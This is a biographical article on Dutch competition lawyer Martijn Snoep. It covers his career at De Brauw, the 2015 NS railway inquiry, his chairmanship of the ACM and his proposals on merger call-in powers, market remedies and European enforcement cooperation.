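# Martijn Snoep: from competition lawyer at De Brauw to chair of the Dutch competition authority

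## What did Martijn Snoep do before he became a regulator?

Martijn Snoep (born 1968), a Dutch competition lawyer, spent his career at one law firm, De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek, before becoming chair of the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) on 1 September 2018. At De Brauw he advised companies on much the same competition rules that he now enforces at the ACM, the Dutch regulator for competition, consumer protection, energy, telecoms, transport and post.

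### Competition law and the ACM

Competition law deals with market power, which is a firm's ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. In *More tools to combat market power, please*, a blog post from his time as chair, Snoep described it as a position in which companies can act independently of customers, suppliers and competitors. Market power can harm suppliers and employees as well as shoppers, because a powerful buyer can push down the prices and wages it pays.

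The law has three main parts. The cartel ban forbids companies to make agreements that restrict competition, such as fixing prices, sharing out customers or rigging bids. The ban on abuse of dominance forbids companies with a great deal of market power to use it to shut out rivals or exploit customers, though dominance is legal. Under merger control, companies whose turnover exceeds a set level, the notification threshold, must report a merger to the authority before they complete it, and the authority can approve it, attach conditions or forbid it.

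The Netherlands adopted a Competition Act on the European model in 1998 (Gerbrandy and Lavrijssen, 2015, *Mededingingsrechtelijk Procedurerecht*). A new body, the Nederlandse Mededingingsautoriteit (NMa), enforced it. Snoep was by then several years into his career, so he practised under the modern Dutch regime from its start until he became a regulator.

The ACM was created on 1 April 2013, when the government merged the NMa with the post and telecoms regulator OPTA and the Consumer Authority. The merger was part of a programme for a smaller and more decisive central government, according to *Evaluatie ACM*, an evaluation by the consultancy Berenschot (Vunderink, Huberts and colleagues, 2026). A further law of August 2014 brought the powers and procedures of the three predecessors into one system.

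The ACM makes decisions independently, but it has no legal personality or employees of its own. The economics ministry supplies its staff and the ACM directs their work, an arrangement that was later debated. Its investigators can demand documents and enter business premises, and the authority can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover. It can also accept binding promises from a company instead of imposing a penalty. Because of these powers, companies pay lawyers to check their agreements beforehand, guide mergers through review and challenge the authority's findings.

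### A competition practice with few public traces

Snoep studied law at Erasmus University Rotterdam from 1987 to 1992 and joined De Brauw in 1991, before finishing his degree. Announcing his appointment, the ACM (2018) said he had spent 28 years at the firm. He worked from its offices in Amsterdam and Brussels, the seat of the European Commission, and advised businesses on competition law in the Netherlands and abroad. The firm's notice, *Martijn Snoep appointed new chairman of the ACM* (2018), gives the same outline of his career.

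Neither account names a client or a case, and little else about his casework is public, so it is unclear which industries he knew best or how often he had dealt with the ACM and its predecessor on clients' behalf. In 2010 he mentioned a competition case in South Korea, proceedings in Abu Dhabi and joint ventures in South America as examples of the firm's work, but he named no clients and did not claim to have handled the matters himself. He also wrote a column for the journal *Markt & Mededinging* ("Market and Competition").

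His work as a manager is much better documented.

### Running De Brauw after the financial crisis

De Brauw chose Snoep to succeed Mark Biesheuvel as managing partner from early 2010, for a first term of four years. Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site, reported that the firm cut its management board from four members to three at the same time. About six months into the job, Snoep told Advocatie that lawyers used to regard the post as something of a chore. It had become full-time work, and his competition practice now came second. He liked it, though he admitted he had not yet mastered all the skills it required. He thought lessons from ordinary companies only partly applied, because a law firm's partners are its workers, owners and managers.

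He took over after a bad year. De Brauw had done very well in 2008, but in 2009 work on mergers, acquisitions and finance fell away and revenue dropped by about 20%. Snoep attributed the drop to clients having less work overall, and said the firm had kept its share of it.

The cuts fell on the support staff. Nearly 100 of them left within a year, during the same period as the firm's move from The Hague to Amsterdam's business district, the Zuidas. Not all were dismissed; some retired, and others did not want the commute. The firm ended up with about 350 lawyers and 250 support staff, a ratio Snoep called fine. Lawyers now shared pools of secretaries instead of having one each. Snoep was also looking for outside companies to take over labour-intensive work such as reviewing documents for large lawsuits, though he still doubted the quality available in India.

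Law firms traditionally bill by the hour, so the client carries the risk that a job takes longer than expected, whereas a fixed fee shifts that risk to the firm. Snoep said in 2010 that rates had come under pressure but that De Brauw had not given up hourly billing, and that clients sometimes hesitated when the firm offered a fixed fee. He argued that a fixed fee set in competition with other firms suited De Brauw because it would show how fast the firm worked. Five years later most clients still chose hourly billing, by then with weekly reports on what the firm had done and what it expected to do next. This account comes from the firm's side and doesn't include the clients' views.

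In 2015 he was blunter about the boom years. He said demand had exceeded capacity, so the top firms could raise prices almost every year, and rates rose faster than inflation. In some matters it was normal to ask a client for a premium on top of the bill because the work had gone well. Snoep thought this had made lawyers conceited and called the correction of 2009 a good thing. A competition economist would recognise his description, although it was of a market-wide shortage rather than dominance by any one firm.

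### Alliances in place of a merger

The British firm Linklaters joined De Brauw's European alliance in 1998 and later absorbed the Belgian, German and Italian members. In 2001, before Snoep took charge, De Brauw's partners unanimously decided to stay independent, according to the firm's *Alumni Newsletter* (2026). De Brauw then reduced its Dutch offices to one, in Amsterdam, and built close ties with Slaughter and May in Britain, Hengeler Mueller in Germany and Uría Menéndez in Spain.

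Snoep defended this model in the 2010 interview. He said that about 90% of the law that mattered to his clients was roughly the same everywhere, but that a foreign lawyer would not know which 10% differed. De Brauw therefore worked with independent local firms, at least two in each jurisdiction, and gave the client one team, one contact and one bill. A network without a common brand is less visible, but the firm had lower overheads, more freedom to choose a local partner, and fewer conflicts of interest, where a firm cannot take a case because it already acts for the other side.

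It is hard to judge from the figures how well the model worked. According to the interview, De Brauw broke with Linklaters in 2002 and its international work had doubled every year since. Eight doublings would be a 256-fold increase, so the claim can hardly be literal. Still, De Brauw became the largest law firm in the Netherlands while independent, overtaking its neighbour NautaDutilh in 2009.

The Beijing office, which opened in March 2010, followed the same pattern. Two De Brauw lawyers worked there alongside the firm's British and Spanish partners. They mainly sought Chinese companies that wanted to invest in Europe as clients, and were surprised that they could also help some existing Dutch clients in China. Geert Potjewijd, who later succeeded Snoep as managing partner, set up the office and led it until 2014.

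### Opening up the legal profession

Snoep also used his position to argue for easier entry into his profession. He first proposed in *Het Financieele Dagblad*, the Dutch financial daily, that anyone who passed an entrance test should be able to start the professional training for lawyers, whatever they had studied. He thought a physicist or a psychologist could make a good lawyer.

Academics objected. Britta Böhler, a professor who specialised in the legal profession, pointed out that professional training would have to cover all the teaching of law, leaving trainees much less time for practice. Snoep answered that universities or private schools could design short, intensive courses. The columnist Lucien Wopereis liked the idea but thought it incomplete, because law firms decide how many trainees they take on and so control how much competition they will face. Wopereis argued that if Snoep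 wanted an open market, newcomers should also be free to set up on their own straight away.

In 2014 Snoep proposed a narrower plan, supported by the heads of four other large firms. Applicants would still need a master's degree in law, but their bachelor's degree could be in another subject if it included the equivalent of a year of legal education (Advocatie, 2014). He wanted lawyers with some grounding in economics, psychology and the social sciences. The following year he criticised the bar's rules. Firms had to give trainees three-year contracts, although they usually knew within six months whether someone was good enough. Only lawyers could own a law firm, which kept out investors who might fund a different kind of business. De Brauw could manage under these rules, but Snoep thought they did most damage in the market for private individuals and small businesses.

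These arguments about barriers to entry may foreshadow his work as a regulator, but Snoep was also a large employer who wanted a wider choice of recruits, and his proposals on training would have benefited De Brauw. His criticism of the ownership rule is better evidence of conviction, since new competitors with outside money would not have helped an established firm.

### The railway inquiry of 2015

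The most public trouble of his time in charge came from an inquiry into Nederlandse Spoorwegen (NS), the state-owned railway company and a client of De Brauw. The fullest account is Alex Brenninkmeijer's *Was hier sprake van dubbele petten?* (2015), titled after the question of whether the firm had worn two hats.

NS and its rival Veolia had competed for the contract to run public transport in the province of Limburg, and Veolia complained to the ACM. On 6 March 2015 the ACM found that NS had broken the Railways Act by passing on sensitive information internally, which could give its subsidiary Abellio an advantage over Veolia, and by failing to make competitors a reasonable offer for related services and facilities. On 19 March, while De Brauw was still contesting these findings on NS's behalf, NS also hired the firm to investigate the irregularities.

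NS published De Brauw's provisional report in April. De Brauw had found no sign in the documents that the executive board was involved, although several NS directors had said the chief executive was. Chris Fonteijn, the ACM chair whom Snoep later succeeded, told the FD that nobody should regard the inquiry as independent and objective. He thought a company's regular lawyers were free to do such work, but that it was partisan. Snoep replied in the same newspaper that there was no conflict of interest. According to Advocatie, he pointed to an explicit agreement with NS, which he said wanted as objective a picture as possible.

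The finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, told parliament that he had no reason to doubt De Brauw's integrity, but he arranged a second opinion to remove any appearance of partiality (Dijsselbloem, 2015). Snoep said he understood why that might be necessary.

While the inquiry was still running, Snoep told the press that the former chief executive, Timo Huges, had known of unfair practices in the tender. In Advocatie's *Ex-NS-topman Huges dient tuchtklacht in tegen De Brauw-managing partner Snoep*, Huges's lawyer confirmed that Huges had complained to the Amsterdam bar, arguing that Snoep had broken the law governing advocates by disclosing confidential findings. Advocatie later reported that Snoep had conceded he spoke too soon and expressed regret, and that Huges had withdrawn the complaint.

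Brenninkmeijer, a former national ombudsman, delivered the second opinion on 28 October 2015. He found no gaps in the questions De Brauw had set out to answer, and he thought its findings followed from the facts it had gathered, though many only recorded conflicting statements. He criticised how the firm had run the inquiry. The chief executive had been able to talk to other directors before and after their interviews, and he stayed closely involved in the reporting until early June, a month after the supervisory board had taken over as client. Meanwhile, another De Brauw lawyer was handling the employment disputes between NS and some of the same directors. Brenninkmeijer concluded that the appearance of partiality therefore remained, but he considered the facts complete enough to close the file. He also called for clearer limits on what advocates may do when they investigate their own clients.

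### When he stepped down

Accounts differ on when Snoep stopped being managing partner. The ACM and De Brauw both give 2016, and De Brauw's *Geert Potjewijd appointed chair of Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP)* (2026) dates the term of his successor, Potjewijd, from 2016 to 2019. Advocatie (2019) says Potjewijd started in 2015. The 2016 date is better supported, because Advocatie reported at the time that Snoep was still responding for the firm as managing partner when Brenninkmeijer's findings came out. The handovers before and after this one both happened at the turn of a year, so a change around 1 January 2016 seems most likely. On either date, he had served well beyond his original four-year term. He remained a partner at De Brauw until he left for the ACM in 2018.

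## How did he become chair of the ACM, and which posts has he held since?

Snoep succeeded Chris Fonteijn, who left office as chair of the ACM on 1 May 2018. Fonteijn had led the ACM and its predecessor, the NMa, for seven years, as PYMNTS reported in *Netherlands competition lawyer named new head of Dutch regulator*. The ACM announced that Henk Don, already a board member, would act as chair in the meantime, and that Mona Keijzer, the state secretary for economic affairs, had reappointed him for five years from 1 April.

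Keijzer signed Snoep's appointment on 13 July. The decision appeared a week later in the government gazette, the Staatscourant, as *Besluit houdende ontslag en benoeming voorzitter van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* (2018). It made Snoep chair for seven years from 1 September and discharged Fonteijn from the same date, so Fonteijn formally remained a member for four months after leaving. Its two articles contain no reasons for the choice, and no public record shows who else was considered.

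### Who appoints the board, and who can overrule it

The *Instellingswet Autoriteit Consument en Markt* (Staatsblad, 2013), the law that created the ACM, sets the rules for its board. The board has three to five members, whom the economics ministry appoints for their expertise and their experience of society. The chair serves seven years and the others five, and each can serve one more term of the same length. Keijzer consulted the cabinet (the Council of Ministers) before reappointing Don, and the cabinet approved Snoep's second term.

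Board members have the most protection from ministers when they decide individual cases. Ministers may not give the ACM instructions about a particular case, and its board and staff may not ask for or accept any. Ministers cannot annul a fine or a decision to block a merger. They can annul only general rules, and only those the ACM had no authority to make. If a minister dismisses a board member, the Staatscourant must publish a notice, with the reasons if the member wants them made public.

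The government has more influence over how the ACM runs. The economics minister supplies the staff and approves the board's internal rules and the rules on which decisions staff may take on the board's behalf. If the minister thinks the rules on staff powers hinder the ACM's work, the minister can ask for a change and order it if it isn't made within thirteen weeks.

### A company lawyer in charge of the regulator

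There is no record of a public debate about Snoep's appointment, though it could easily have caused one. It put a company lawyer in charge of the authority that investigates companies, and the timing made an argument especially likely, only three years after Fonteijn's criticism of De Brauw's railway inquiry.

There is also no public record of a specific rule on former clients, such as a period during which Snoep had to stay out of their cases. The law contains only a general rule that a board member may have no financial or other interests that could put their impartiality in doubt. It doesn't specify how long a former client counts as such an interest. The division of work on the board does little to keep Snoep away from such cases, because he is responsible for both competition and legal affairs. He may well have stepped aside from some cases in the early years, but outsiders cannot check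 this because the clients' names are not public.

### The second term

The Council of Ministers agreed to reappoint Snoep on 4 July 2025. Neither the one-sentence entry in the Ministerraad's *Besluitenlijst van de vergadering gehouden op 4 juli 2025* (2025) nor the ACM's announcement gives the length of his new term, which began on 1 September 2025.

By law, a chair can return only "for the same period", so the second term should also last seven years, until the end of August 2032. This is an inference, but the statute leaves little room for another reading, and the ministry has applied it in the same way to other members. Don got another full five years in 2018, and so did Manon Leijten in 2025, as the ACM reported. This would be Snoep's last term and bring his total to fourteen years. He was still chair in September 2026, when he won the Gouden Peer ("Golden Pear"), a competition law prize,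 according to Mr. Online's *Gouden Peer mededingingsrecht naar ACM-bestuursvoorzitter Martijn Snoep* (2026).

The published reasons for the reappointment come from people who work with Snoep. Jeroen Kremers, who chairs the ACM's Advisory Board, said in the ACM's announcement that the economy needed a strong, independent ACM at a time of economic transitions and geopolitical change, and that Snoep was the right person to prepare its oversight for the future. The two other board members praised Snoep's collegiality, drive, expertise and creativity. Snoep said fighting market power mattered more than ever because it would help the economic transitions succeed and make the Dutch economy more resilient to undue influence. None of them mentioned a particular case or result from the first seven years.

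The Advisory Board had recommended the reappointment, but it has no formal powers. The ACM's own board took the initiative to set it up in 2024, and it is based on internal rules that the minister approved, not on statute. It advises on strategy, operations, finances, relations with ministries and major changes to the organisation, but is not involved in the decisions that the ACM takes under its legal powers.

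The advisory council also talks to board members about their performance. According to the ACM's *Verslag Raad van Advies*, it began evaluating each of them yearly in 2025, which gave it a basis for advising on reappointments. The council therefore assessed Snoep's work before his second term, but the report does not include the assessment, and the council's members owed their role to the board he chairs.

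The Advisory Board already tries to work like a supervisory board, and hopes to become one if the government makes the ACM a fully separate public body. It had limited access to the minister responsible, and the economics minister at the time turned down its request for a meeting about the ACM's governance and performance.

### How the three board members divide the work

The board has three members, the legal minimum. The ACM lists their responsibilities as follows.

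| Board member | Since | Responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Martijn Snoep (chair) | 1 September 2018 | Competition; health care; strategy and communication; legal affairs |
| Manon Leijten | 2 March 2020 | Energy; telecoms, transport and post; Digital Services Act and Data Act; Office of the Chief Economist and ACM Academy |
| Martijn Ridderbos | 1 January 2025 | Consumer protection; corporate services; the "I-domain" programme; Taskforce on Data and Algorithms |

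Snoep is the only one of the three with a law degree. Leijten and Ridderbos both trained in business economics. Leijten was the top civil servant at the finance ministry for six and a half years, and Ridderbos was vice-chair of Leiden University's executive board for eight.

All three board members handle work on technology companies. Leijten is responsible for the Digital Services Act, the EU law on the duties of online platforms, and the Data Act, which covers access to data from connected devices. Ridderbos handles cases where a platform misleads its customers, and Snoep handles those where it shuts out a rival. The full board has the final say on every decision. Snoep is also responsible for communication, which helps explain why so much of the ACM's public argument appears under his name.

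### The European Competition Network

Snoep's competition work also involves the European Competition Network (ECN), through which the European Commission and the EU's national competition authorities coordinate enforcement. The network is based on Regulation 1/2003, an EU law that lets national authorities enforce the EU's bans on cartels and abuse of dominance.

When the ACM opens a case under those bans, it informs the Commission and must send it the planned decision at least 30 days before ordering a company to stop an infringement. The authorities can exchange evidence, and they allocate a case to whichever is "particularly well placed" to handle it. If the Commission opens its own proceedings, the national authorities lose the power to act in that case.

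Snoep wrote in a blog post, *From coordination to cooperation, a step change in EU competition law enforcement*, that national authorities now bring 85% of public enforcement cases under EU competition law. This figure probably overstates their share of the work, because it counts cases regardless of size and the Commission tends to take those that affect the whole EU.

The heads of national authorities take part as part of the job and meet to discuss policy with the Commission's competition department, while their staff deal with cases and sit on working groups. The chair of one authority has no power over another, so Snoep's influence there depends on persuading the other heads and on what the ACM can contribute.

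### His proposals for the network

Snoep wants to change how the network handles what he calls regional cases, which affect several member states but not the whole EU. The ACM asked for joint investigation teams and joint decisions in a submission to the Commission, which MLex summarised in *Netherlands's ACM urges greater European cooperation on antitrust probes* (2025). The blog post explained the idea in detail. On 4 March 2026 Snoep presented it to the European Parliament's working group on competition policy, in a speech the ACM published as *Contribution of Martijn Snoep to the European Parliament's working group* (2026).

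Some regional cases involve neighbouring countries. Suppliers might divide up the Benelux market, or a manufacturer might stop shops in one country from buying its products more cheaply in the next. Other cases involve distant countries where companies behave similarly because the regulations or markets are similar. Snoep's example is excessive prices for medicines.

Snoep is not satisfied with either of the current ways to deal with such a case. The Commission can take it on, but its resources are limited and Snoep agrees that it should put EU-wide cases first. Otherwise, each national authority can investigate separately. Several teams then establish the same facts, the company has to deal with all of them, and they may reach different conclusions. Two authorities could also punish the company for the same conduct, which is known as double jeopardy.

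Snoep worries that some cases will be too big for one national authority but not important enough for the Commission. The blog post calls this enforcement gap a serious risk. But neither the post nor the speech names a case that the authorities missed because of it, so it is hard to tell how large the gap is.

The first remedy is a joint team of national authorities to investigate cartels, abuse of dominance or a whole sector. Each authority would collect evidence with its own national powers and share it with the others. Each would keep a separate but identical file, so that the courts in every country could check how the authorities had used their powers. The team would then write a joint statement of objections, the document that sets out the case against a company. After that, each authority would hold its own hearing and make its own decision under national law. Cases could come from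 the national authorities or, by delegation, from the Commission.

This would save a lot of duplicate work, but Snoep admits that it would leave the risks of conflicting outcomes and double jeopardy in place. That is why the proposal goes on to joint decisions, for which the blog post considers three models:

- **The Commission decides** on the basis of the team's investigation. There would be one outcome, but the Commission would have to find the staff, and it might not give regional cases priority. National authorities might also be less keen to investigate if someone else takes the decision.
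- **Each authority issues a nearly identical decision**, preferably at the same time. Countries would keep their own procedures and could adapt the fines to local circumstances. The courts in each country would still review their own authority's decision, though, and could disagree with one another.
- **The authorities adopt a single decision** under a procedure in Regulation 1/2003. This would remove the risk of conflicting decisions, but it would require the most drastic change to the law.

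In the speech, Snoep said that the ideal would be joint decisions enforceable in all the participating countries, and conceded that this "raises legal and procedural questions". He was franker in the blog post, where he wrote that none of the models would be legally easy or free of controversy, and that a single decision would need "deep constitutional thinking" in the EU and its member states. He doesn't explain which court would hear an appeal against a decision that applied in, say, both Belgium and the Netherlands. He expected some readers to call the plan idealistic or naive, and admitted that they might be right.

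Snoep sees the planned revision of Regulation 1/2003 as the opportunity, because joint teams need a clear legal basis and that regulation is the obvious place for it. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that imposes special duties on the largest online platforms, provides a precedent. National authorities have worked in joint teams with the Commission under the DMA since 2024. It is a better precedent for joint investigations than for joint decisions, since the Commission alone decides whether a platform has broken the rules.

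In the same speech, Snoep supported a call-in power for mergers below the notification threshold and a New Competition Tool for markets that work badly even though no company has broken the law. The Dutch lower house has since approved the call-in power for the ACM (Rijksoverheid's *Aanpassing mededingingswet*, 2026).

### International offices and side posts

The ACM belongs to the ECN as an institution and also takes part in the International Competition Network (ICN), an informal worldwide network of competition authorities. There is no sign that Snoep has personally held an office in such a body. The ACM's list of his other positions includes no office in the ECN, the ICN, the EU's high-level group on the DMA or the OECD's competition committee. The list is not conclusive, because the ACM may regard work in those bodies as part of the chair's job and leave it out.

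The International Competition Network (ICN) lists 22 people in its Steering Group, including the heads of six national authorities from the EU, but neither Snoep nor anyone else from the ACM. The list is undated, but its American members place it in 2025 or later, so it doesn't rule out a seat in earlier years. It was Fonteijn who served as vice-chair of the ICN, alongside Alejandra Palacios Prieto and under the German chair Andreas Mundt, as the ACM announced in *Chris Fonteijn named International Competition Network vice-chairman*.

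Snoep does hold several personal side posts, for which the ACM gives no starting dates:

- board member of the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank that works on energy, transport, technology, media and telecoms
- member of the scientific council of the Global Competition Law Centre at the College of Europe in Bruges
- chair of the trustees of the Europa Institute at Leiden University
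- board member of the Aruba Fair Trade Authority, the competition authority of Aruba
- substitute judge at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal
- member of the supervisory board of the Van Gogh Museum in Amsterdam

Companies challenge the ACM's fines at the district court in Rotterdam and then at a specialised appeals tribunal in The Hague, so Snoep does not hear these cases in his judicial post.

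## What has he argued for as chair?

Most of what Snoep has published as chair is about market power and two legal powers he thinks the ACM needs to deal with it: the call-in power for small mergers and the market remedy power, the Dutch version of the New Competition Tool. He also wants competitors to feel freer to cooperate when this serves a public goal. Since 2025 he has increasingly linked market power to Europe's dependence on American technology.

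### Why market power worries him

Snoep's objection to market power is partly political. In August 2023 he compared competition to the separation of powers, arguing that a democracy should spread economic power just as it divides government power among several institutions. He likes to quote John Sherman, the senator behind the first American antitrust law, who argued in 1890 that people who refuse to live under a king should not accept one over production and trade.

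In *Big companies, big risks* (April 2024), Snoep gave a longer list of harms. Besides squeezing suppliers such as farmers and journalists, powerful companies can exploit consumers' biases through manipulative design, leave society to pay for their pollution, and sway political debate. Competition law covers only some of these harms, so he called for the whole government to act together. He also argued that the state should own any natural monopoly, such as a network that nobody could profitably duplicate, because in private hands it is "a license to print money".

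Snoep distinguishes three ways to deal with market power. An authority can prevent it by blocking mergers and breaking up cartels, weaken it, for instance by getting a dominant company to open its network to rivals, or control its effects, such as by acting against an excessive price. He ranks control last. The courts set a high bar for calling a price unfair, and he thinks the ACM could not manage companies' quality or innovation even with hundreds more staff. The call-in power would help the ACM prevent market power, and the market remedy power would help weaken it.

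Snoep has also argued that more competition doesn't solve every problem. On the ACM's tenth anniversary, he wrote in *More competition is not always the best solution* (2023) that a free market may only work if consumers are free too. Many are locked in with a supplier or react to sales techniques without noticing. More sellers don't help them much, so he wants the government to protect them directly. He repeated the point in the ACM's *Competition fosters an innovative and resilient society* (2026), saying that competition contributes to solutions but is no "holy grail".

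### Has competition weakened?

In *Updating competition enforcement* (November 2024), Snoep wrote that the number of companies in most American and European markets had fallen over several decades, often at the expense of competition. He gave no Dutch figures. The ACM published some on 26 January 2026 in the first edition of its annual *State of the Market*, which covered 2011 to 2023. *No competition?* (2026), by the ACM's chief economist, Paul de Bijl, explained the three groups of indicators used in the report.

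The first group of indicators measures concentration. One adds up the turnover shares of the four largest companies in a sector. The other, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, adds up the squares of all the companies' shares, which gives large companies more weight. A sector with four companies that have 25% each scores 2,500. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, the score is 5,200, although the four-company share is 100% in both cases.

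The second group measures how easily companies overtake one another, based on how many enter and leave and whether the largest keep their positions. The third group measures results. It includes the markup, which is the gap between a price and the cost of producing one more unit, and the Boone indicator, which measures how strongly profits respond to differences in costs. When competition is strong, efficient companies take more of the profit from inefficient ones.

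On average, concentration and markups rose, most of all in sectors where they were already high, and fewer companies entered or left markets. Economics minister Heleen Herbert concluded in her *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026) that competition had probably weakened, and noted similar trends in Germany, Britain, Ireland and Canada.

"Probably" is the right word because, as De Bijl warned, no indicator is conclusive, and the figures cover sectors and leave out imports and exports. One company could own most of the restaurants in a town without making the national restaurant sector look concentrated. A sector with two Dutch producers looks concentrated even if most customers buy from abroad.

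The figures also don't show why competition weakened. Herbert's explanations, taken from the ACM's report, include higher fixed costs, network effects and changing consumer tastes, none of which requires misconduct or a harmful merger. The Dutch central bank's *Healthy markets, healthy growth* (2026) also found little business dynamism, but mostly attributed it to small businesses that barely grow. Another reason for care is that the ACM's report laid the groundwork for the new powers the ACM has proposed, according to *Dutch antitrust in 2026* (2026) by the law firm Clifford Chance. The evidence gives reason for concern about competition, but it shows little about how much those powers would help.

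### Small takeovers and the call-in power

Companies must notify the ACM of a merger if at least two of them each have €30 million or more in Dutch turnover and their combined worldwide turnover exceeds €150 million. In November 2023, Snoep argued in *Small mergers, big problems* that these thresholds miss two kinds of harmful deal. In a roll-up, which the Dutch call "stringing beads", a large company buys small competitors one at a time, as private equity firms have done with veterinary and GP practices. In a killer acquisition, a powerful company buys a young firm that might have become a rival but has little or no turnover yet.

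He compared several remedies. Lower thresholds, as in Germany and Austria, would bring in many harmless deals. Lower thresholds for selected sectors would often come too late, after a company had gained market power. Thresholds based on market share, as in Spain and Portugal, leave companies unsure whether they must notify, because market boundaries aren't always clear. He preferred a call-in power, which Sweden, Norway, Italy and Ireland already had. He admitted that it also creates uncertainty, so he suggested letting companies notify voluntarily and giving the ACM a short deadline, for example three months after the companies announce a deal.

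Julian Bushoff, a member of parliament, turned the idea into a bill, which the lower house passed in September 2026. According to Rijksoverheid, companies will have to notify a merger when both have at least €75 million in turnover, and the ACM may call in a smaller deal when one of them has at least €50 million. Bushoff's *Wet inroepbevoegdheid ACM* (2026), the June text of the bill, sets out the procedure, but its call-in threshold was still €30 million.

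Suppose a company with €200 million in Dutch turnover announces on 1 March that it will buy a start-up with €2 million. Under the present law it need not notify, and the ACM cannot review the deal as a merger. Under the bill it still need not notify, because the start-up is far below €75 million, but the buyer's turnover puts the deal within the ACM's reach:

1. The ACM has four weeks, until 29 March, to ask for information. If the companies kept the deal quiet, the four weeks start when the ACM learns of it, or at the latest six months after the agreement takes effect.
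2. The ACM sets a reasonable deadline for the answer, say 12 April. If the answer is incomplete, it can ask for more, which stops the clock.
3. It then has four weeks, until 10 May, to call in the deal. It needs reason to believe that the deal could significantly impede competition.
4. If it does so, the companies must notify the deal and wait four weeks before completing it. The ACM then reviews it like any other merger and can clear it or require a permit, which means a further investigation.
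5. If the companies have already completed the deal, they must still notify it. Should the ACM refuse a permit, they have thirteen weeks to undo the purchase.

The higher thresholds came from the government. In the ministry's *Kabinetsreactie initiatiefwetsvoorstel inroepbevoegdheid* (2026), Herbert estimated that they would cut simple cases, which the ACM approves without detailed reasons, from about 130 to about 40 a year. The ACM had proposed a notification threshold of only €50 million.

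The change also creates a small gap. Two international companies with €45 million each in Dutch turnover, and much more abroad, must notify a merger today. Under the bill, neither the notification requirement nor the call-in power would apply to them. Herbert inferred from the ACM's figures that the authority would not miss any major cases. A chain that buys up local practices could also avoid review until it, or a company it buys, reaches €50 million.

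The senate still had to approve the bill after the September vote and does not appear to have voted on it by early December 2026. The ministry expects the law to take effect in 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Autoriteit kan ook kleinere overnames beoordelen door nieuwe wet* (2026).

### Objections to the call-in power

The employers' organisations VNO-NCW and MKB-Nederland objected to an early draft. In their response on Internetconsultatie.nl, the government's consultation site, they wrote that it would reverse how merger control works, because the ACM could look into any small deal afterwards. They expected unnecessary paperwork and less certainty for investors, without clear proof that the benefits justified either.

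The draft had no turnover limit then. Bushoff (2026) explained in *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* that he had added one because of such complaints. He also promised that the ACM would publish guidance and give companies an informal opinion before a deal. Herbert said she had heard concerns about paperwork and legal uncertainty, but had seen no sign that the power would slow investment.

These changes help small companies that merge with each other. They do less for founders who hope to sell to a large company, since the ACM can still review those sales. In *The 2025 Dutch general election*, Snoep (2025) saw an advantage for other buyers, because a company with market power can currently usually outbid a smaller one that wants to grow through the same takeover.

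Members of the Christian Democratic party CDA asked why the power had to cover the whole economy. Bushoff answered that nobody can predict which sectors will see harmful deals, and that by the time the government singles one out, the damage is often done. The CDA members also asked whether existing law was enough, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the 2023 Towercast case that a takeover by a dominant company can be an abuse of its position. Bushoff answered that abuse cases are meant to punish serious offences, so they rightly require more proof than a review meant to prevent harm.

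### Passing called-in deals to Brussels

Some small takeovers affect several countries, and the European Commission may be better placed to review them. In 2023 Snoep could still cite the "Dutch clause" in EU merger law. The ACM had used it to refer deals in medical diagnostics, specialist software and computer chips to the Commission, even though they fell below the Dutch thresholds. He found it odd that the ACM could refer such a deal when it affected European trade, but had to let it through when the harm was purely Dutch.

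The Court of Justice closed that route in September 2024, in a case about the American gene-sequencing company Illumina. It ruled that a national authority cannot refer a deal it has no power to review under its own law. A call-in power could reopen the route by giving the authority that power. The chip maker Nvidia disputes this before the EU's General Court, after Italy's authority called in its purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software manages computing power for AI, and referred it to the Commission.

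When Snoep spoke to the European Parliament's working group in March 2026, the case was still pending. He said the ACM supported the Commission, which thinks the current merger regulation allows such referrals. If the Commission loses, national authorities may each have to review a called-in deal for their own country. The ECN is drawing up best practices to keep their rules similar.

### Bad markets without an offence

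The market remedy power deals with a different gap. In a market with only a few companies, each can follow the others' price rises and spend little on service or innovation without any agreement. Because this involves no cartel or abuse, the ACM can investigate the market but then only recommend a new law. It has studied savings accounts and vets in this way.

With the new power, the ACM could order changes after an investigation, such as requiring companies to make prices easier to compare, give competitors access to something they need, or make it easier for customers to switch. It would not impose fines or establish liability, because no one would have broken the law. Snoep wants the Commission to have a similar power, the New Competition Tool, as Mario Draghi recommended in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. The Commission and the national authorities would divide the work much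 as they do for cartels and abuse of dominance.

The obvious objection to this power is that companies would have to follow the regulator's orders even if they had done nothing illegal. Snoep called it "a valid question" whether an independent regulator should have it. He pointed out that Britain's authority has had such a power for over 75 years, that Germany, Italy and Denmark introduced theirs more recently, and that the ACM can already impose similar measures in telecoms and energy.

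He also proposed three safeguards. The ACM would have to complete a thorough economic analysis within a time limit and let companies and customers respond to its provisional findings. The courts would check the evidence and whether the measures were proportionate. The minister could annul a measure that conflicted with another public interest, such as national security or privacy. The minister already has a similar power to allow mergers that the ACM has blocked.

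The last proposal is a notable concession from the head of an independent authority. It would make an elected politician answerable for the trade-off, but it would also give companies someone to lobby after losing at the ACM. The economic analysis would be difficult too, given how cautiously de Bijl interprets the national indicators. Snoep's suggestion that the power need not cost extra looks optimistic, since companies would probably challenge the orders in court.

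The coalition agreement includes the power, according to the economics ministry's *Kamerbrief Marktremediebevoegdheid* (2026). In September 2026 the ministry was still preparing a proposal, so critics had no bill to compare with Snoep's assurances.

### When competitors may work together

Snoep thinks fear of the cartel ban stops companies from making some useful agreements. The ACM has therefore advised dozens of companies on joint sustainability plans, and he says the rules usually allowed more than the companies thought. He has also called on farmers to cooperate where the law allows it.

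In *Competition authorities have a role in creating new European suppliers* (April 2025), Snoep applied the same approach to strategic autonomy, meaning less dependence on suppliers outside Europe. He wrote that buyers wait for a European supplier that is good enough, while suppliers wait for enough customers before they can improve. Banks could solve this by jointly buying cloud services (computing power and storage over the internet) from a new European company. Defence companies could develop an air defence system together, much as Airbus began as a joint European effort to build wide-body aircraft.

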